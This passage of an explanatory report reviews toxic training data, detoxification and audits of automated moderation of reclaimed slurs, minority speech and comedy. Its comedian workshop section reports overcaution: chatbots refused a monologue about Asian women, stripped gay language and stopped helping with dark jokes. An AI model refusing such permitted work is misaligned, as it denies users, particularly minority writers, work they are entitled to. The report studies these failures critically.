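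The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues didn't measure stereotypes, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't measure toxic output or try to suppress it. Stereotypes and toxic output don't necessarily fall together, because a model can be polite and still portray bankers as Jewish. It is quite possible that training on 4chan text makes a model both easier to steer away from insults and more prejudiced.

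The kind of toxic text may matter as well. BabyLM's toxic sentences come from subtitles, books and other ordinary sources, whereas the 4chan posts all come from /pol/, a single board with its own slang. Olmo-1B may therefore have learned to recognise that board's style rather than toxicity in general, and such a distinctive style would be easy to steer away from. Repeating the experiment with toxic text from many sources would show whether the benefit depends on that style.

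For now, the best choice seems to depend on how the model will be further trained and used. Filtering makes more sense for a model that people will use without further training, or can download and alter. For a chatbot that gets preference training and stays on the company's servers, there is a reasonable case for a light filter that keeps some toxic text. The case for keeping toxic text is strongest for a model built to detect abuse.

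### What remains untested

The largest gap is scale. Olmo-1B was trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. If 0.6% of those were toxic, the share Welbl and colleagues found in C4, Llama 3's training data would have included 90 billion tokens of toxic text, more than three times Olmo-1B's entire training set. If a model needs a certain number of toxic examples to represent toxicity clearly, large models may already get enough, even after filtering, but they may not if it needs a certain proportion. Li and colleagues varied the number and the proportion together, so their results can't show which matters, and they advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

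Most of these experiments used Perspective to score toxicity. Perspective mainly detects rudeness, so a treatment that taught a model to demean people politely would appear to reduce toxicity. Human ratings would help, but of the DPO, steering and rewriting studies described here, only *CausalDetox* and the 2021 dialect study collected any.

None of these studies tested jokes. Steering a model away from rude words could fail to prevent the driving-school joke, which contains none, and could suppress dark humour that demeans nobody. A model that continues ordinary sentences safely may also be less safe when a user asks it for a joke.

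Another reason to test the 4chan models on text by and about minorities is that steering a model away from toxicity might make it avoid mentioning Jewish or gay people at all. Li and colleagues listed the 50 tokens closest to the direction for toxicity in two of their models. The list for the clean model includes "Gay" and "rapper", while the list for the model with 25% 4chan data includes "Jew" and "Jews" along with "stupid" and "worst". These lists are only a rough guide, because they also contain many meaningless fragments and the steering used separate directions within the attention heads.

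Checking would take very little compute compared with training the models. Researchers could take the paired tweets in African American English and white-aligned English, add harmless sentences that mention minorities, and measure each model's loss on them before and after steering or DPO. If loss rose more on the minority text, and the rise was larger in the models trained on 4chan, part of the apparent gain in safety would have come from making the models worse at predicting text by or about the people it was meant to protect.

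## What does automated moderation do to minority speech and comedy?

Moderation systems judge what people write, and they make mistakes similar to those of the toxicity filters and detoxification methods that change what a model learns or writes. In audits published from 2024 to 2026, moderation systems often flagged harmless posts by or about minorities because of a single word, and one system let through most hate that contained no slurs. Newer systems can apply a written policy, which makes them easier to adjust, but they are still unreliable at judging reclaimed slurs.

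### From word lists to written policies

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces how moderation tools developed. The earliest were word lists, which users could evade by changing a letter. Platforms then turned to classifiers, trained on posts that people had labelled according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If the platform changes a rule, it has to retrain the classifier.

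In the newest approach, called policy-as-prompt, a language model receives the written policy and a post, and decides whether the post breaks the policy. A moderator can change a rule by editing a sentence. In October 2025 OpenAI released two downloadable models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. They are slow and expensive to run on every post, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own products, OpenAI sometimes uses small classifiers to choose what a slower model of this kind should examine.

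In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, and it had started testing tools built on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It has since begun to deploy more advanced AI systems, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, cautiously welcome Meta's latest approach to moderation in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They say better models could reduce mistaken removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also urge Meta to publish its test results.

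### Why a written policy leaves cases open

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, which anyone can check, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving, which require someone to weigh the circumstances. Keydar, Mor and colleagues argue in *Bending the Rules* (2026) that Facebook's hate speech policy came to read more like a set of rules over the years, but that language models apply such policies more like standards. In effect, a model draws a vast number of fine distinctions that nobody wrote down or can easily inspect.

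The policy for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, prohibits content that targets people's identity, such as racial slurs, but permits positive references to a protected group. If a Black user affectionately greets a friend with the n-word, the policy doesn't specify whether the slur or the affection matters more, so the model has to classify the greeting without that guidance.

Adding an exception for every such case makes a policy longer, which may make the model applying it less accurate. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, and giving the model several policies at once slightly reduces its accuracy. Palla and colleagues cite research in which trivial changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, altered a model's answers.

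Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the company that built the model also gives it instructions, which take priority over a platform's policy. Moderators can't see those instructions, so they may think they are writing a firm rule when it can be overridden.

### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested how well such systems recognise reclaimed slurs. They used the 300 community-labelled posts from *IYKYK*, which contain the n-word, the b-word or the f-word. By majority vote, the labellers classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

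Chance and Chang compared four moderation systems with four general-purpose models, and used Perspective as a baseline. They had to convert the moderation systems' answers, which were of different kinds, into a choice between "reclaimed" and "derogatory".

| Moderation system | Answer counted as "derogatory" | General-purpose counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | "Derogatory" | GPT-4o |
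| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | "Unsafe" | Llama 3.1 8B |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | More than a 50% probability of breaking the policy | Gemma 2 9B |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | "Harmful request" | WildLlama 7B |

Chance and Chang's five-layer audit examined how each written policy treated reclaimed slurs, the systems' decisions, the explanations for those decisions, how the results differed between slurs, and whether adding definitions to the prompt helped.

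No system agreed well with the communities. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement expected by chance. A program that labelled every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more than 59% of the time, and only after receiving definitions.

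The moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than the general-purpose models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, GPT-4o slightly beat Omni-Moderation, and the two Llama models were practically tied. WildGuard did worst, at 37% accuracy. It flagged every reclaimed post as harmful but, judging by its accuracy, only about 90% of the derogatory ones.

LlamaGuard 3 also flagged a large share of the reclaimed posts containing the n-word or the f-word. Nearly all its flags were for hate, whether the post was reclaimed or derogatory. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but it scored many derogatory posts containing the b-word close to zero for hate.

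"Unsafe" doesn't mean "derogatory", so converting one label to the other may make these systems look worse at understanding slurs than they are. LlamaGuard covers 14 kinds of hazard, including sexual content, and WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. But a platform that removed everything the systems flagged would still have removed the posts that used reclaimed slurs.

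The annotators and the models also answered different questions, because the annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' first prompt didn't mention this. Nearly half of the posts (141) came from DynaHate, whose examples were designed to fool classifiers. A model that labelled one of these derogatory may have reasonably treated it as written by an outsider.

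### Worse results for Black communities

The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. For the n-word, every kappa was negative except Llama 3's, which was only 0.04.

The models' written explanations showed a similar gap. They often mentioned LGBTQ people without being asked to when they called the f-word reclaimed, but their explanations of the n-word as reclaimed referred vaguely to "communities" and "empowerment" and seldom named Black people until the prompt asked them to consider group membership.

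Chance and Chang suggest that models recognise the b-word better because its reclaimed use is common among dominant groups too, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The labels may also contribute, because annotators agreed least about the n-word, and a majority vote among people who barely agree is too noisy for any system to match closely. Even so, a platform using these systems would probably make more mistakes about Black users' reclaimed language than about the other two kinds.

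### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the models a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume that the author belonged to the group. This helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildLlama less accurate. Chance and Chang left LlamaGuard and WildGuard out of this test because they considered those models' policies fixed. LlamaGuard's policy may be adjustable, however, since Neumann and colleagues describe the original Llama Guard as taking its list of hazards as an input.

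ShieldGemma improved the most. Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation, and its F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the statement made ShieldGemma more lenient overall. For the n-word, the average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and by 0.13 for derogatory ones. Its F1 of 0.64 is also lower than the 0.74 that a program would score by calling every post reclaimed (2 × 0.59 / 1.59).

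The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations than on their judgments. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent in explanations for all three slurs and displaced more specific observations, for example that a post used the b-word affectionately. The models also repeated the prompt's terms whichever verdict they reached.

A harder task was to classify the slur's use into one of eight categories, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

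| Model | Accuracy without definitions | Accuracy with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildLlama | 28% | 5% |

Most models improved, but WildLlama began assigning the same three categories regardless of the post. Even the best model was wrong more than half the time.

The results for Omni-Moderation need particular caution. Chance and Chang describe it as a system that returns scores, but they also report labels and explanations from it without fully saying how they obtained them. Those labels and explanations closely resembled GPT-4o's, so they may not reflect how the scoring system behaves on a real platform.

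Most of the models date from 2024, and several are small. Newer models may do much better, especially those built to follow a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which the audit didn't include.

### Twitch's filter

Streamers on Twitch, a live video site, can turn on a tool called AutoMod to hold back offensive messages from viewers in the chat. Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). They opened channels that only they could see, set the discrimination filters to the strictest level, and had bots post over 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

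| Source of messages | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *Social Bias Frames* | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| *ToxiGen* | 7% | 2% |
| *Latent Hatred* | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

Twitch's AutoMod missed more than three-quarters of the hateful messages. On DynaHate it blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, so its decisions did not distinguish between them. The 9% figure for *Social Bias Frames* may be a little unfair to Twitch, because Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive.

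AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect offensive messages. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. A bigot could therefore say much the same thing without being blocked by avoiding slurs. Users could also often disguise sensitive terms, since some simple changes to spelling or punctuation cut detection from 100% to 4%.

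Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words used "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive words or phrases and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, so it could hardly distinguish teaching about prejudice from expressing it. These figures don't measure how often AutoMod blocks ordinary chat, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity.

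AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they appeared alone or among harmless ones. Language models prompted with Twitch's guidelines caught considerably more hate, which is a good argument for policy-based moderation. But a chat filter has to respond almost instantly. Twitch may also have improved AutoMod since the audit.

### Gender-queer writers

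*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) studied reclaimed slurs in tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. It cites an earlier finding that a toxicity algorithm used for *New York Times* comments rated tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

Researchers turned 109 tweets into templates by removing the slur, then filled the gap with each of eight terms, including "queer". Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the term refers to, and 82.4% harmful if the author didn't.

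Three language models judged the same posts, first without any information about the author. In another version, the prompt said that the author belonged to the group and gave four worked examples with explanations. Dorn and colleagues report precision and recall, from which one can estimate how many harmless posts the models flagged. For GPT-3.5 without context:

1. About 117 of the 752 posts (15.5%) were harmful when written by a member, which leaves 635 harmless ones.
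2. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts, or about 113.
3. Only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful, so it flagged about 630 in all.
4. It therefore flagged about 515 harmless posts, or 81% of them.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged: no context | Harmless posts flagged: group and examples | Harmful posts caught: no context | Harmful posts caught: group and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 97% | 90% |
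| Llama 2 | 70% | 21% | 90% | 78% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 65% | 28% |

The examples made a large difference. Telling the models only that the author belonged to the group helped GPT-3.5 somewhat but didn't help Llama 2.

Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, such as one that refers to the group as "us". No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these posts. But the published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and when harmful posts are so rare, even a modest number of false alarms makes F1 low. GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, which is terrible but better than the 81% it flagged overall. The models may therefore have made some use of clues about the author's membership.

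These rates would be lower for ordinary posts by gender-queer people, because Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that a toxicity classifier had already rated highly toxic. All three models are also several generations old.

### Comedians and the chatbot's editor

A chatbot's refusals can also restrict what people write before they publish anything. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes three-hour workshops in which 20 professional comedians tried writing with chatbots. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the other ten joined online later. All performed live and already used AI in their work, and each received £300.

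The comedians spent about 45 minutes trying to write material they would be comfortable performing, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) or Google's Bard. They then filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience in groups. They gave the chatbots an average of 54.6 out of 100 for supporting creativity, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Many found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or a structure but had to supply the jokes themselves. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

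Several comedians objected to the filtering. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the chatbot refused, citing its commitment to a "respectful and inclusive environment". Another said the chatbot had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third couldn't use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to make the same points. A fourth said the chatbot had removed the gay language from their material. A fifth said it had stopped helping with dark jokes because it treated them as a sign of suicidal thoughts.

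The comedians called this censorship for two main reasons. The filters blocked material by and about minorities more than material about the majority, which made it harder for people from minorities to write about their own lives. The filters also acted too early, because comedians often start with crude or offensive material and revise it before anyone hears it. Several wanted to make those decisions themselves. Mirowski and colleagues add that minorities have long used offensive language to mock the powerful and resist prejudice, and a filter that checks only the words can't detect that purpose.

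"Censorship" is a strong word for a refusal by one writing tool, since the comedians could still write and perform whatever they liked. The complaint about unequal treatment is more serious. A tool that helps some people write about themselves and refuses to help others discriminates between them, even if its developers meant to protect the people it refuses.

The study shows that these refusals happened and why they frustrated people, but not how common they were. Its twenty participants already used AI and don't represent comedians in general. To protect their anonymity, Mirowski and colleagues collected no demographic data, so the study can't compare minority comedians with others. The researchers also expected complaints about censorship and asked about it directly. The contrast between the Asian women and the white man comes from single requests with different wording, one "about" a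 group and the other "from the perspective of" a person.

The workshops also can't show what caused the problems. Some comedians blamed a lack of minority voices in the training data, which would make a model's jokes bland or inauthentic even without a filter. But one comedian doubted that an AI should be able to reproduce a Black comic's voice at all, because this could become cultural appropriation.

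Kim and colleagues tested later models, from 2024 and 2025, and found that they still treated groups unequally. Refusals also affect political writing. In its first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board asked popular models for critical flyers and poems and found them significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. Repeating the comedy workshop with current models and matched requests about different groups would show how much has changed for comedians.

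### Telling the model who is speaking

Of the proposed remedies, information about the speaker has the best experimental support, at least when it comes with worked examples. The speaker's identity clearly matters to people. A rule that allowed every post in Dorn and colleagues' dataset when an in-group member wrote it, and removed every post when an outsider did, would agree with the annotators more than 80% of the time.

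Platforms could easily supply some of this context. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the poster's account name, biography and stated country. But profiles are incomplete, and people can lie in them.

Suppose members of a group write 800 friendly posts containing a reclaimed slur, and outsiders write 200 hostile ones. A platform allows the slur only if the author's profile mentions belonging to the group. If 40% of the members' posts come from such profiles, the platform still removes 480 friendly posts. If 10% of the outsiders' posts come from profiles that falsely claim membership, 20 hostile posts get through. Once trolls learn about the rule and that share rises to 50%, 100 get through.

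A platform could reduce these errors by inferring people's race or sexuality from their posts and contacts, or by asking for proof. Either way, it would hold information that many people have good reasons to keep private. A gay person who isn't out shouldn't have to tell a company they are gay to keep a post online.

If automated moderation took a post's audience into account, users wouldn't have to declare an identity to use reclaimed slurs. A forum for queer users could allow these slurs from everyone in it, just as a comedy club tolerates jokes that would be out of place at work. However, hostile outsiders could join the forum, and members could still use slurs to hurt each other.

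Worked examples have a different limitation, which is that somebody has to collect them for each community and language. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. Examples of reclaimed use were scarce, and usage varied between the languages.

### Letting communities write the policy

Mirowski and colleagues propose adapting models to the norms of particular communities instead of to a single global standard. Policy-as-prompt could in principle allow a community to do this by writing its own rules.

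There is indirect evidence on whether communities could improve moderation by writing their own definitions. In Chance and Chang's audit, researchers wrote the definitions, which helped some models and hurt others. A community might write better ones, particularly if it included examples of its own speech, but the audit didn't test this. Members also disagree about what to allow, so a community would need a fair way to settle its rules before giving them to a model.

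Neumann and colleagues object that governing a community involves more than writing a prompt. When volunteers apply their own rules, they discuss hard cases and revise the rules as norms change. If a model takes over, they may lose that experience and start rewriting the rules to suit the model. They may also keep the prompt secret to prevent evasion, which would stop members from reading the rules that govern them. Neumann and colleagues therefore want models to assist human moderators, not replace them. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of communities that have handed moderation to a model.

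### Adjustable filters

Letting users choose how strict a filter should be takes few resources and requires no personal information, but it works only if the filter can tell harmful speech from harmless speech reasonably well. Once an AutoMod filter was on, making it stricter increased the share of hate it caught by only about 1.1 percentage points. Relaxing it from the strictest setting to the middle one still left 89.5% of the supportive sentences blocked.

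The case for looser filters is stronger for private writing. One of the comedians thought that performers should be able to set a chatbot's filters, and an adult drafting a routine alone harms nobody by reading a bad joke. But anyone who wants hateful jokes to post could choose the same setting. A developer can't tell from the request which user is which, though it could keep strict limits on the worst material while relaxing them for dark humour or discussion of racism.

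### Appeals to people

Chance and Chang recommend leaving cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. OpenAI's guide likewise advises developers to send ambiguous cases for manual review. A reviewer can ask the author what a post meant, and the author can explain a joke, without the platform keeping a record of everyone's identity. Neumann and colleagues add that somebody must be accountable for a decision, and a model can't be.

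But these recommendations rest more on argument than evidence, since none of the three measured how often reviewers correct mistakes about reclaimed slurs. Reviewers from outside a community may make the same mistakes as the model, and those from inside it may disagree. Appeals also put the burden on the person the system wrongly silenced, and restoring a joke the next day is no use in a live chat.

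Companies are turning to AI partly because human review is expensive, so they may be reluctant to pay for more of it. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but its 20 members can examine only a tiny share of them. In *What We're Working on Next*, the Board says it plans to develop industry standards for appeals and do more work on AI enforcement.

A platform could check whether appeals protect minority speech by publishing how often reviewers reverse its decisions for each slur and language. It could compare slurs without knowing anyone's identity. Reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, because people who expect to lose may not appeal.
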